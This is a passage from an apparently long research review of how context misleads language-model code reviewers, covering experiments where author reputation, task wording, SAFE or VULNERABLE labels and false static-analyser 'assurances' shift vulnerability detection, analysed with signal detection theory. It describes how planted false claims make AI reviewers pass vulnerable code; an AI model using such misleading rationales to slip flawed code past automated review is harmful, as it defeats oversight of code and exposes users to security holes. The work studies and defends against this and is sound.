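The largest difference in the experiment is in the number of findings Codex reported on buggy changes, which was 9.4 per review with the redacted package and between 2.4 and 4.0 with the others. ribrewguy concludes that redaction makes Codex three to four times more thorough (against the strong package it is closer to 2.4 times) and that most of the extra findings are real, because few were nits (trivial complaints). But a finding can be wrong without being trivial. In Song's experiment with planted errors, reviewers from a different model family labelled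 55% of their false positives Major or Critical, although Song did not check by hand whether some of those were real defects. Codex also caught no more of the planted bugs with the redacted package than with the mild and moderate ones.

A gap this wide is probably not chance. The adversarial request is a more probable explanation than the missing self-assessment, because a model told to "assume something was missed" has good reason to list more. However, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

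### Grading by keyword

A program searched each review for keywords to determine whether the reviewer had caught the planted bug, and it took the severity from the section where the keywords appeared. ribrewguy points out that this method can record a miss when a reviewer describes the bug in words that aren't on the list, and a catch when a reviewer describes a different problem using some of the listed words.

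The second error matters because reviewers often raise an alarm for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) describes a reviewer that blocked a dangerous pull request because of how the code displayed a secret, when the actual vulnerability was a missing check of who owned the data. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that when GPT-4o rejected buggy solutions to small programming problems, it described the symptom correctly in at least 94% of cases on each of three problem sets, but identified the type of bug in only 58% to 71%. A keyword list made of symptoms would count nearly all of those reviews as having found the bug.

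Based on spot checks, ribrewguy estimates that the program is right 90% to 95% of the time and expects the differences between arms to be larger than the errors. At that rate, 4 to 8 of the 80 grades on buggy changes would be wrong. Codex's scores of 70% and 80% differ by a single review.

Errors of this size may not fall equally on every arm, which would make them more harmful. A reviewer who has read about "boundary conditions" may repeat the phrase without finding the off-by-one error, which would inflate the strong arm's score. A review with nine findings also contains more words that could match by accident than a review with two, which would favour the redacted arm. Song reports a similar bias. The matching program compared findings with a Korean answer key, but 20 of the 30 reviews in one run of one arm were in English, so it may have given that arm too little credit.

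A model can do the grading instead. For *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two security researchers labelled 50 findings without seeing the model judge's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48. In the other two cases, the judge had rejected what both researchers considered a match. ribrewguy plans something similar, with the keyword program as a first pass and a model checking the uncertain cases. For the other tests of the skills, ribrewguy's *Evaluations* already describes a grader that reads each output and cites evidence for each decision. Whoever does the grading should not know which arm a review came from.

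### The missing arms

ribrewguy lists two arms for the next round. In one, the author's self-assessment describes the work correctly and without excess confidence, which would show whether overclaiming causes the effects or whether any self-assessment does. In the other, the code contradicts the author, who claims for instance to have "addressed the SQL injection concern" while the hole (which lets an attacker slip commands into a database query) is still there. The Rust package already comes close to this, and Codex's perfect score in that arm is a reason not to assume that a false claim will lower detection.

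The accurate arm may help reviewers. Guo and colleagues found that coding agents' reports on their own work revealed 19 of 24 injected omissions, although this depends on the agent being honest. A rule that removes every self-assessment also removes these admissions.

The list lacks an arm that removes the self-assessment without adding the adversarial request. The next round will have the same confound unless it includes such an arm or gives every arm the same request. ribrewguy also wants at least five runs of each combination instead of two. That would give a better estimate of how much a model's reviews of one change vary, but the reviews would still cover only five bugs. Reviewing twenty bugs and twenty clean changes once each would take 40 reviews per arm from each model, ten more than five runs of the present six changes, and would give much better evidence about bugs in general.

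## Author reputation, task wording and earlier verdicts on known vulnerabilities

With only one clean change, ribrewguy could not tell whether a confident author made the reviewer less accurate or just less likely to report problems. Telling these apart takes hundreds of defective items, each paired with a clean version, which Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) had for *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. They asked eight language models whether code with documented security faults was safe or vulnerable, and varied only the sentence or two before the code.

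The added sentences state who wrote the code, what the reviewer should look for, or what an earlier check concluded. They are cues but not quite rationales, because they don't explain the code. Pull requests contain the same kinds of information, though. For example, authors often write in the description that the code has passed its checks.

### Thirteen prompts for each function

The main test used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public collection that pairs each one with a benign version of the same function (*Reva*, 2026). The researchers added 1,242 Java and 970 Python functions from a second collection. The Java and Python functions are all vulnerable, so they show changes in detection but not in false alarms.

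There were three kinds of context, each with two wordings, and each wording had a reassuring and an alarming version:

| Context | Reassuring version | Alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| Author, security reputation | A principal security engineer, formerly of Google's Project Zero | A newly hired junior developer |
| Author, other reputation | A long-time contributor with thousands of accepted performance patches | A first-time contributor whose earlier work elsewhere was rejected as inefficient |
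| Task, consequences | Recognising safe code prevents delays from false alarms | Missing vulnerable code can cause a damaging breach |
| Task, goal | Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Identify potential violations of the guidelines |
| Earlier verdict, explicit | An automated analysis marked the code SAFE | The analysis marked it VULNERABLE |
| Earlier verdict, implied | The code passed the pre-merge security checks | The code did not pass them |

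A thirteenth, neutral prompt only asked for a review. Both versions of each function appeared with every sentence, so the SAFE label was correct for only one of them. The model had to answer in a fixed format with a yes or no, a line number, a confidence level and an explanation of at most ten words.

### How far the verdicts moved

Shahriar and colleagues call a model susceptible if the share of functions it flags differs at all between the reassuring and the alarming version of a context. In their notation, C⁺ is the reassuring context, C⁻ the alarming one, S a piece of code, and f = 1 a verdict of "vulnerable":

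Pr[f(C⁺, S) = 1] − Pr[f(C⁻, S) = 1] ≠ 0

All eight models meet this definition, but that means little because chance alone would make the two shares differ slightly. The researchers tested each difference in detection with McNemar's exact test, which compares how many verdicts changed in each direction. Of the 144 differences (eight models, six wordings, three languages), 133 were statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the experiment three times on a subset, the differences typically varied by about 3 percentage points.

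The researchers measured the size of each effect by dividing the change in a model's detection rate by its rate under the neutral prompt, ignoring the direction of the change, and averaging the results. The average was 33.2% for task wording, 23.5% for earlier verdicts and 18.4% for author reputation. Because these figures are relative, a model that seldom flags anything can look more susceptible than one whose detection rate changed by more points. The wording about consequences changed DeepSeek V3.1's detection rate by 19.8 points from a neutral rate of 32.6%, a relative shift of 61%. It changed LLaMA 4's rate by 36.3 points from 91.3%, a relative shift of only 40%.

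The next table covers C and C++ and uses the first wording of each context. Each cell gives the percentage-point rise in detection, then in false alarms, when the alarming version replaces the reassuring one.

| Model | Security reputation | Consequences | Explicit verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 | 12.6 / 12.6 | 36.3 / 30.6 | 9.2 / 9.3 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 17.6 / 18.4 | 35.0 / 36.8 | 40.9 / 44.6 |
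| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.9 / 16.1 | 19.8 / 23.1 | 25.4 / 20.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 21.6 / 23.5 | 25.5 / 29.9 | 27.7 / 24.4 |
| Mistral 3 | 23.5 / 25.1 | 29.7 / 27.3 | −9.4 / −13.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 / −5.8 | 21.5 / 21.7 | −9.3 / −10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 / −1.6 | 13.6 / 18.7 | 28.1 / 32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 / 3.4 | 19.9 / 20.6 | 4.3 / 5.3 |

Task wording shifted every model in the expected direction. Reputation affected the five open models about six times as much as the three commercial ones. People respond to reputation too. In Butler and colleagues' *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Microsoft engineers rated the same code as less secure when its author had a junior title.

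An author's description usually reassures, so for everyday review the drop below the neutral prompt matters more than the full difference between reassuring and alarming prompts. The principal engineer's name lowered detection by 7 to 17 points in the two LLaMA models, Mistral and DeepSeek, while the junior developer's name raised it by at most 7. The reassuring sentence about consequences lowered detection by 25.4 points on average, and its alarming counterpart hardly changed it. Weaker reassurance had a smaller effect. In five models, the explicit SAFE label shifted detection by 11.1 points on average, and the statement that the code had passed its checks shifted it by 4.1. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) also reports lower detection in all six of its models when the prompt asserted that the code was free of the specific vulnerability.

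### Models that moved the other way

GPT 5.2 flagged 94.0% of the vulnerable functions when the prompt named the principal engineer, 89.6% when it named the junior developer and 90.1% when it was neutral. The VULNERABLE label lowered its detection rate to 81.1%. Mistral also flagged fewer functions after an explicit VULNERABLE label than after a SAFE one, but the implied verdict shifted its detection rate by 21.6 points in the expected direction. Both patterns recurred in Java and Python. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that an explicit claim makes GPT suspicious, but they leave the reversals unexplained.

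Claude's overall detection rate in C and C++ barely changed with the author's reputation, but some individual verdicts did. It flagged 12 vulnerable functions only when the author was junior and 15 only when the author was the principal engineer. The researchers interpret this as two opposing effects that cancel out. Random variation would also produce about equal numbers of changes in each direction, and 27 changes among 435 functions is not many. Running the same prompt twice and counting the changed verdicts would show how many to expect by chance. In Java, Claude's detection rate was 9.7 points higher with the principal engineer, so the reversal there is probably real.

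### Discrimination and leaning

In nearly every row of the table above, detection and false alarms move together. Signal detection theory, which radar engineers and psychologists developed around 1950, can describe this by assuming that a reviewer judges how suspicious each item looks and flags the items above some threshold. Defective items look more suspicious on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap.

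Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. Leaning, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both come from the detection rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer does no better than chance. The value of c is negative if the reviewer tends to flag and positive if it tends not to. Psychologists use the same formulas for human observers, as in the paper *Flowers in the Attic*, where people look for faces and flowers in visual noise.

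All the figures in this example are invented:

| Situation | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Cue that changes leaning | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.25 | −0.36 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Cue that destroys discrimination | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.25 |

Both cues lower detection by 20 points. With the first, false alarms also fall, so d′ stays near 0.6 and only the threshold for flagging code changes. With the second, the reviewer flags defective and clean code equally often, so its verdicts do not distinguish between them.

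The formulas assume that both groups of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether the theory describes language models that judge whether a text is AI-written. According to the theory, raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% should move only the threshold. The threshold moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share, so the threshold could not move. The formulas also cannot be applied directly to rates of 0 or 1, where z is infinite. Researchers usually add a small constant to the counts, as *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) does in its analysis of when models refuse requests.

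### Models with little discrimination to lose

Shahriar and colleagues did not calculate d′, but they concluded in the same terms that context controls how readily a model flags code, whether or not the code is vulnerable. In a straight-line fit across 48 combinations of model, context and wording in C and C++, false alarms changed by 0.994 points for every one-point change in detection (95% interval 0.916 to 1.073). Precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, stayed mostly near 50%.

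When Shahriar and colleagues changed the task from verifying compliance to identifying violations, Qwen's detection and its false alarms both rose by 30.4 points. This suggests that security instructions could also increase false alarms, which Braz and colleagues could not measure because their experiment on such instructions had no clean version of the code.

However, the models could barely tell the twins apart even with the neutral prompt. Applying the formulas to the published rates gives these values:

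| Model | Detection | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 | 91.3% | 90.8% | 0.03 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 52.2% | 49.4% | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.6% | 27.9% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 39.3% | 38.2% | 0.03 |
| Mistral 3 | 81.6% | 83.1% | −0.06 |
| GPT 5.2 | 90.1% | 86.0% | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 63.5% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7% | 80.0% | 0.54 |

A reviewer that can't tell the twins apart flags both at the same rate in every arm, so its detection and false alarm rates move together. Its precision stays near 50% because half the functions are vulnerable. The near-perfect match between the two rates for the five open models is therefore almost guaranteed. The results show that context changed how often these models flagged code, but they can't show whether it would make a competent reviewer worse at telling the twins apart.

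This is partly because the clean twins make the test very hard. In *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026), a small model that scores functions for memory-safety faults ranked a vulnerable function above an unrelated benign one 73% of the time, but above its own repaired version only 56% of the time (chance is 50%). A repair may change a single token. A function shown in isolation may also lack information needed to judge it, such as whether the calling code has already checked the input.

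Claude had some ability to distinguish vulnerable from benign functions, and the explicit verdicts barely changed it. It flagged 61.2% of vulnerable and 51.3% of benign functions after SAFE, and 89.2% and 83.7% after VULNERABLE. Its d′ was 0.25 after SAFE, 0.27 with no label and 0.26 after VULNERABLE, while c was −0.16, −0.48 and −1.11 respectively. After the sentence about breaches, Claude flagged 67.1% of vulnerable and 67.3% of benign functions, so its d′ was about zero. One drop among dozens of comparisons may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that context never harms discrimination.

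The researchers also report a utility index, the rise in detection over the neutral prompt minus the rise in false alarms. It was positive in 14 of the 48 combinations, none of them from a commercial model, and Gemini and Claude generally did worst. The index penalises models that already flag most vulnerable code. Suppose Gemini's threshold moved by 0.4 towards flagging while its d′ stayed at 0.54. Detection would rise only from 91.7% to 96.3%, and false alarms from 80.0% to 89.3%. The index would be about −4.7, although the model had become no worse at telling the twins apart.

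### Reviewers that could tell the difference

Two other experiments applied signal detection to reviewers that did better than chance. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images. Each answer came with no explanation, a plain justification, the reasoning that had produced it, or a deliberately persuasive argument. These explanations are closer to an author's rationale than a name or a label is.

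Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers and 23.3% of the right ones. With a plain justification, they rejected 29.7% of the wrong answers and 12.6% of the right ones. The average threshold moved towards acceptance by about 0.4. The average d′ barely changed, although d′ rose for about half the judges and fell for the rest. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Generic text with no argument for the answer moved the threshold slightly towards rejection, so the mere presence of an explanation did not cause the shift towards acceptance.

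Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a shift in the opposite direction in *Beyond Accuracy*. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, with either no account of how an assistant had verified each recommendation or accounts of varying detail. Half the recommendations broke one of the user's requirements, and the models could always see a review that exposed the fault. They caught 99.3% of the faults with no account and 100% with the most detailed one. But in the most affected model, rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%.

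Chen and colleagues attribute this rise to leaning, but that is hard to confirm. A shift in the threshold alone would have raised detection too, and detection was already near perfect, so it had little room to rise. Their experiment does show that an account of careful checking can make a reviewer more suspicious, even when the account falsely claims to have checked the broken requirement.

### When a change in leaning is reasonable

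Shahriar and colleagues consider whether the models were using the context sensibly. They argue that looking harder at a junior developer's code should not lead to more false alarms, because the benign functions have nothing wrong with them. They also point out that a principal engineer's name does not remove a vulnerability.

Signal detection theory gives a reason to doubt the first argument. A sensible reviewer sets its threshold according to how common defects are and how serious each kind of error is. If junior developers write more vulnerable code, the reviewer should flag their code more readily, which will increase both detections and false alarms. For a reviewer with a d′ near zero, the context is almost the only evidence it has. One of the two sentences about consequences mentions the harm from false alarms and the other the harm from misses, so moving the threshold in response is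 reasonable in principle.

The size of the shifts is harder to justify. LLaMA 3.3 flagged 52.2% of the vulnerable functions with the neutral prompt but only 10.6% with the sentence about avoiding delays, which contained no information about the code. The open models also responded more to a reputation for fast code than to one for security, with average differences in detection of 24.2 and 18.5 points, respectively.

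Some of the extra detections also missed the actual flaw. GPT 5.2 passed nine vulnerable functions under both the neutral and junior-developer prompts, then flagged them when told the principal engineer had written them. It named the actual flaw in two cases, was partly right in two and wrong in five. In one function, duplicate names in the input could crash the program, but GPT 5.2 reported a nonexistent "potential dangling pointer" (a reference to memory that is no longer valid).

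The detection rate counts a correct verdict as a success even when the reasoning behind it is wrong, and such cases can be common. *Beyond True or False* (2026) reports that a small Llama model detected over 80% of vulnerabilities when only its verdict had to be right, but fewer than 10% when its reasoning also had to be right.

### Defects that need tracing

Context had less influence on some kinds of defect than on others. Two of the researchers sorted the 14 most common classes into those that a reviewer can recognise from a familiar pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice, and those that require tracing values or the program's state, such as dividing by zero. They agreed on 13 of the 14 before discussion.

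| Context | Average shift in detection, tracing needed | Average shift in detection, recognisable pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Author reputation | 17.0 points | 8.6 points |
| Earlier verdict | 16.8 points | 10.5 points |
| Task, goal | 23.2 points | 18.0 points |
| Task, consequences | 25.7 points | 24.8 points |

Dividing by zero was the class most sensitive to reputation, at 24.3 points, and freeing memory twice was the least sensitive, at 5.0. The researchers suggest that a familiar pattern gives a strong signal, while harder cases lie near the threshold, where a small influence changes the verdict. Some of the ranking may be noise, because the averages ignore the direction of each difference. Chance differences therefore add up instead of cancelling, and they are largest in classes with few examples. The reassuring sentence about consequences lowered detection by a similar amount in both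 groups, so the last row shows almost no difference.

### Ten words to explain a verdict

The answer format may have contributed to these results. Shahriar and colleagues capped the explanation at ten words so that verbose and terse models would be comparable, and they acknowledge that the cap may have constrained reasoning. They also told models to write nothing before the structured answer, in which the verdict came before the explanation. A model without a separate reasoning stage therefore had to commit to a verdict before writing any analysis.

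The response format weakens the researchers' claim that models reach a verdict from the context and justify it afterwards, because it forces that order on any model that doesn't reason privately first. It could also explain part of the difference between defect types. A reviewer can spot a familiar pattern quickly, but tracing a value through a function takes several steps, and the prompt gave the models no space to write them down.

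Letting the models reason in writing before they answer might not make them much better at telling vulnerable code from its repaired version. In *From Lab to Reality* (2025), asking four models to reason step by step brought no consistent gain, and every model judged fewer than 6% of the vulnerable and repaired pairs correctly under every kind of prompt. Written reasoning could still make the verdicts less dependent on context. An experiment could test this by running all thirteen prompts twice, once with the ten-word format and once with space to work through the code before the verdict.

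## True and false notes about the same line of code

An author's description usually makes a claim about the code that a reviewer can check, such as that a function tests an index before using it. The job titles, warnings about consequences and SAFE labels that Shahriar and colleagues showed their models make no such claim. Liu and Gao gave language models checkable notes, some true and some false, about functions with documented security faults. The true and false notes concerned the same operations in the same functions.

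The notes are written like the output of a static analyser, a program that examines source code without running it. Developers often give such output to a language model and ask it to judge the code. Like a reviewer with an author's rationale, the model then has both the work and specific claims about it, and can either check the claims or accept them. Whether a claim is true, such as a claim that the code tests an index, doesn't depend on who wrote it.

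The effect could be larger here than with an author's text, because the prompt told the models that the analysis "is exact for this function's code", and a review request seldom gives such an assurance about an author's claims. Models do accept authors' claims without checking them, though. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judge models assessed contest programs alongside arguments from the model that had proposed each program. When several of the judge models wrongly accepted a program, they had nearly always taken a shortcut, most often by restating the other model's claims instead of verifying them.

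### Six sets of notes

The main set contains 187 pairs of vulnerable and patched C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, which Shahriar and colleagues also used. Liu and Gao kept functions of at most 150 lines whose faults are usually visible within the function itself, such as reading beyond an array, using a null pointer or dividing by zero.

They then wrote an analyser that lists the risky operations in a function. For each one, it reports conditions that the code guarantees on every path to that point ("holds here") and things the function does not guarantee ("concern"). For example, if the code returns early when an index exceeds 255, the analyser records that the index is at most 255 from there on.

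The gpac function mentioned earlier, which failed to rule out negative values of `pps_id`, shows what the models saw. This is a simplified extract from the vulnerable version:

```c
11   if (pps_id > 255)
12       return -1;
13   pps = &avc->pps[pps_id];
```

In the patched version, line 11 also returns early if `pps_id` is below zero. OSV's *CVE-2021-30022* (2021), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that a flaw of this kind in gpac can crash the program.

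The researchers showed each function with up to six sets of notes. The false assurance in the table is the researchers' wording, and the other examples are illustrations.

| Condition | Example for the gpac function | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | (no text) | 374 |
| All true notes | Every note the analyser produced | 374 |
| Relevant true notes | Vulnerable version: "Nothing here ensures that pps_id is not negative." Patched version: "pps_id is between 0 and 255." | 189 |
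| Irrelevant true notes | "Nothing here ensures that the buffer at line 30 is not null." | 183 |
| False assurance (vulnerable versions only) | "pps_id >= 0 is checked before this access (line 12)" | 83 |
| False alarm (patched versions only) | "Nothing here ensures that pps_id is not negative." | 97 |

A note counted as relevant if it concerned code close to the lines the repair had changed and mentioned a variable from those lines. The models never saw the repair. The researchers made false assurances by replacing each relevant concern about a vulnerable function with an invented guarantee that cited a specific line. They usually made false alarms by taking a concern that the repair had resolved, attaching it to the patched function and deleting the true note that contradicted it.

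The later conditions cover fewer functions because only some functions have notes near the repaired lines. The models were prompted to reason step by step and give the verdict on the last line, whereas in Shahriar and colleagues' format the verdict came before a ten-word explanation.

### True notes hardly helped

Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by 0.02 for deepseek-chat (95% interval −0.03 to +0.07) and by the same amount for deepseek-flash, which generates reasoning before its answer. Relevant true notes raised accuracy by 0.06 and 0.04 respectively, but neither increase was statistically significant. Irrelevant true notes left accuracy unchanged, so extra text in this format had no measurable effect by itself.

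A preliminary experiment suggests why. Liu and Gao extracted 337 claims about program structure from deepseek-chat's reasoning on small Python programs, such as whether a given line runs, and all were correct. The model could already work out what a static analyser would report. Its errors in security audits were omissions and misjudgements, which a list of facts does not correct. The way the facts were presented had a larger effect. Of 30 pairs, the model judged both versions correctly in 10 without notes and in 11 with them. When Liu and Gao presented the same true facts as a checklist to work through, the number fell to 5 or 6, because the model declared more functions safe after completing the list.

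Without notes, deepseek-chat found 45% of the vulnerable functions and flagged about 27% of the patched ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. Deepseek-flash, which had a high detection rate but many false alarms, has a d′ of about 0.4. The two models distinguish vulnerable from patched functions about equally well, but they have very different thresholds for flagging a function. Both do better than most of Shahriar and colleagues' models, and both have some ability to discriminate that a false note could reduce.

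### False assurances and false alarms

If a false note lowers detection compared with no note, the cause could be that the note is false or that any note draws attention to one operation. Liu and Gao therefore compared false notes with true notes about the same operations. Both kinds of note had the same format and placement, so the presence of a note cannot explain a difference in detection.

The next table gives these matched comparisons for the four models the researchers ran first. Each cell shows the share of correct verdicts with true notes, the share with false notes, and the p-value from McNemar's exact test. The comparisons cover 83 vulnerable and 67 patched functions, except for deepseek-v4-pro, which they ran on a subset of 29 vulnerable and 28 patched functions.

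| Model | Vulnerable functions found (true notes → false assurance) | Patched functions cleared (true notes → false alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 0.75 → 0.64 (p = 0.012) | 0.67 → 0.79 (p = 0.008) |
| deepseek-flash | 0.87 → 0.90 (p = 0.51) | 0.37 → 0.55 (p = 0.008) |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 0.97 → 0.83 (p = 0.13) | 0.29 → 0.32 (p = 1.00) |
| qwen-plus | 0.88 → 0.87 (p = 1.00) | 0.31 → 0.39 (p = 0.30) |

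With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had found with true notes, while the reverse happened for only one. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven models that Liu and Gao tested. The alarms made deepseek-chat and deepseek-flash more accurate, apparently because the models looked at the operation in question, found the check that was supposedly missing, and judged the function safe.

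The two conditions behind the fall from 0.75 to 0.64 differ in more than truth. The true notes on a vulnerable function include a concern about the code near the repair, and in a case like gpac's that concern leaks a clue by naming the missing check. When the researchers replaced it with a false assurance, they removed a useful hint as well as adding a falsehood. The comparison therefore measures how much worse a false assurance is than a true warning. Authors rarely supply such a warning, because an author who knows about a missing check usually adds it.

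The matched comparison doesn't show whether a false assurance is worse than no note, which is what matters for everyday review. Across all vulnerable functions with relevant notes, true notes raised deepseek-chat's detection by about 6 points over no notes. If the same holds for the 83 functions, a rough estimate is that deepseek-chat would have found about 69% of them without notes, and that the false assurances lowered its detection by about 5 points.

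Another of their results suggests that the missing warning explains part of the drop. When the researchers deleted every "holds here" line, including the invented guarantees, detection in the false-assurance condition did not improve. But this is hard to interpret because the deletion also removed true guarantees, and removing those lowered detection by 10 points in the condition with relevant true notes.

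### Measuring movement towards the claim

Accuracy is a poor measure of deference when models lean strongly one way. A model that flags nearly every function has little room to flag more after a false alarm and may be far enough over its threshold to ignore a false assurance. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes moved verdicts towards what the notes claimed, compared with true notes about the same operations:

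Δ_as = P(SAFE | false assurance) − P(SAFE | relevant true notes)

Δ_al = P(VULNERABLE | false alarm) − P(VULNERABLE | relevant true notes)

A = Δ_as − Δ_al

The assurance shift Δ_as uses the vulnerable functions, and the alarm shift Δ_al uses the patched ones. A shift of +1 means the false notes turned every verdict towards their claim, 0 means they had the same effect as true notes, and a negative value means they turned verdicts away from their claim. The asymmetry A is positive if models follow false assurances more than false alarms.

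After false assurances, deepseek-chat stopped flagging ten functions. Eight moved to SAFE and two ended without a verdict. If the one function that moved the other way had been judged safe before, the net shift is 7 out of 83, or about +0.08. Among the 67 patched functions, false alarms led the model to clear eight more, a shift of about −0.12. The asymmetry is the difference between these shifts, about +0.20.

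A cue that changes only the reviewer's leaning would produce an asymmetry (A) near zero. If each kind of false note moved deepseek-chat's threshold by 0.4 standard deviations towards its claim, detection would fall from 75% to 61% and the share of patched functions flagged would rise from 33% to 48%. These shifts of +0.14 and +0.15 would give an A of about −0.01. The observed asymmetry of +0.20 is therefore hard to explain by a change in leaning alone, which is how Shahriar and colleagues explained the effect of their cues. Leaning can still affect the measure, because a model with rates near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

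The asymmetry averaged +0.13 over the first four models (95% interval +0.04 to +0.22). The researchers had defined the measure after seeing these models' results, so they treated the figure as exploratory and tested it again.

### Seven new models

Before running any more models, Liu and Gao wrote down their prediction that the average asymmetry would be positive across seven models from four vendors. They also fixed the data, the analysis program and the treatment of missing answers in advance. The average asymmetry was +0.16 (95% interval +0.10 to +0.24), and it was positive in every model except kimi-k2.6, which flagged 79% of functions even with true notes and barely responded to false notes of either kind. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four models, by 19 points in glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 in qwen3.7-flash and 13 in qwen3.7-max.

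The average combines two groups of models with different results. In the first four models, false assurances moved verdicts towards SAFE by only 0.03 on average, and most of the asymmetry came from false alarms, which backfired by 0.10. In the seven new models, most of it came from false assurances, which moved verdicts by 0.11, while false alarms backfired by 0.06. The shift from false assurances is more useful for judging the risk of misleading rationales, and it was much less consistent than the asymmetry.

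The new models reviewed the same functions with the same notes as the earlier ones, so the replication is good evidence that the pattern extends to other models, but not that it extends to other functions. The researchers' later tests on new functions had more mixed results. On 300 new pairs, false assurances lowered detection by 6 points for deepseek-chat, which was not significant (p = 0.15), and by 11 points for qwen-plus (p = 0.005), which had seemed unaffected on the first set. When Liu and Gao pooled all the functions each model had reviewed, both models lost 8 points. They had not planned this analysis in advance, but it uses 290 functions for deepseek-chat and 224 for qwen-plus, far more than the 83 used to calculate the 11-point drop.

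The registration was internal. The researchers recorded hashes of the document and the analysis program, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the file. However, they deposited the files publicly only after collecting the data, so outsiders have to take the date on trust. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, in which researchers register the procedure publicly and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. The paper's reason is that registration protects against selective reporting only if the data cannot exist yet, and anyone can query a released model at any time.

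Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. When a prompt or setting produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next in 73.9% and 72.7% of cases. Liu and Gao's registration listed seven models by their technical identifiers, so all of the models already existed. They state that they had not run any of the seven on the study's data, and the consistent result across six models makes it unlikely that they chose a model that gave the result by chance. They could have added a public timestamp with very little effort.

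### Whether the models could have refuted the notes

The answers suggest that the models checked alarms but accepted assurances. Liu and Gao searched the answers for wording that disputed a note. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms and 28% of the false assurances. Models typically responded to an alarm by going to the line, quoting the check and calling the note a false positive. When the note was an assurance, they more often repeated it as fact and moved on. Qwen-plus was an exception and disputed 45% of the false assurances and 36% of the false alarms. Its verdict was right in 35 of the 37 cases where it disputed an assurance.

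The word search missed some disputes, but the gap was in the same direction when two language models labelled a sample of answers. They labelled 43% to 50% of the answers as rejecting a false assurance and 70% to 81% as rejecting a false alarm.

False assurances might be harder to refute than false alarms, because a reviewer can refute an alarm by finding one check in the code but can refute an assurance only by showing that no such check exists. Liu and Gao therefore asked deepseek-chat, in a separate request, to compare every claim with the code and mark it confirmed, refuted or unclear.

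| Claims that deepseek-chat had to check | Claims | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| False assurances | 251 | 76% |
| False alarms | 428 | 79% |
| True guarantees | 203 | 2% |
| True concerns | 488 | 45% |

Deepseek-chat refuted false assurances almost as often as false alarms, so it could probably have rejected many of the assurances it let pass during the audits. It rejected only 2% of the true assurances, so it was not simply rejecting everything. It was far less reliable on alarms, rejecting 45% of the true ones. Its success with false alarms therefore partly reflects a general tendency to dismiss alarms, which would also help explain why they backfired in the audits.

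A similar experiment shows the value of testing true claims as well as false ones. Al Mamun, Islam and Ameen (2026), in *Beyond QASecClaw*, gave a small Qwen model evidence about 20 Java programs that can crash on a null value. Some of the evidence was valid and included an input that triggers the crash. The rest were proofs of safety that did not apply, for instance because they left out the failing input. The model accepted at most 3% of the inapplicable proofs, which looks excellent on its own, but it also rejected 70% to 100% of the valid evidence. In some answers, it rejected a valid demonstration of the crash because the program could crash, so it judged the program instead of the evidence.

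Liu and Gao's check leaves the cause of the asymmetry partly open. When results are counted by function instead of by claim, deepseek-chat refuted every false claim about 48 of 57 patched functions but only 36 of their 57 vulnerable counterparts, so false assurances do seem somewhat harder to refute completely. However, changing the direction of a claim in this design also changes the kind of search needed to refute it.

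The wording of the request may have made false assurances easier to identify than they would otherwise be. Its example of a refuted claim was that "the cited line does not contain the claimed check", which is exactly how the researchers had built the false assurances. They ran this test only on deepseek-chat, and a model that checks assurances in an audit without being asked, as qwen-plus did, might do better or worse.

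### A rewording that worked once

If models can refute false assurances but don't try, a better prompt might help. Liu and Gao tested four prompt changes on the 83 vulnerable functions, using deepseek-chat. The most successful replaced "holds here" with "to verify: the tool reports", which presented each guarantee as a claim to check. Detection under false assurances rose from 0.64 to 0.82. The model detected vulnerabilities in 16 functions where it had previously missed them, and missed one it had previously detected (p = 0.001 after correction for testing several changes). Asking the model to quote the code before relying on a note raised detection by 11 percentage points, but this was not significant after correction.

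Printing the text of every cited line next to the note made no difference, so showing a model a contradiction is evidently not enough to make it notice. In the gpac example, the model would have seen the claim that line 12 checks for negative values right next to `return -1`.

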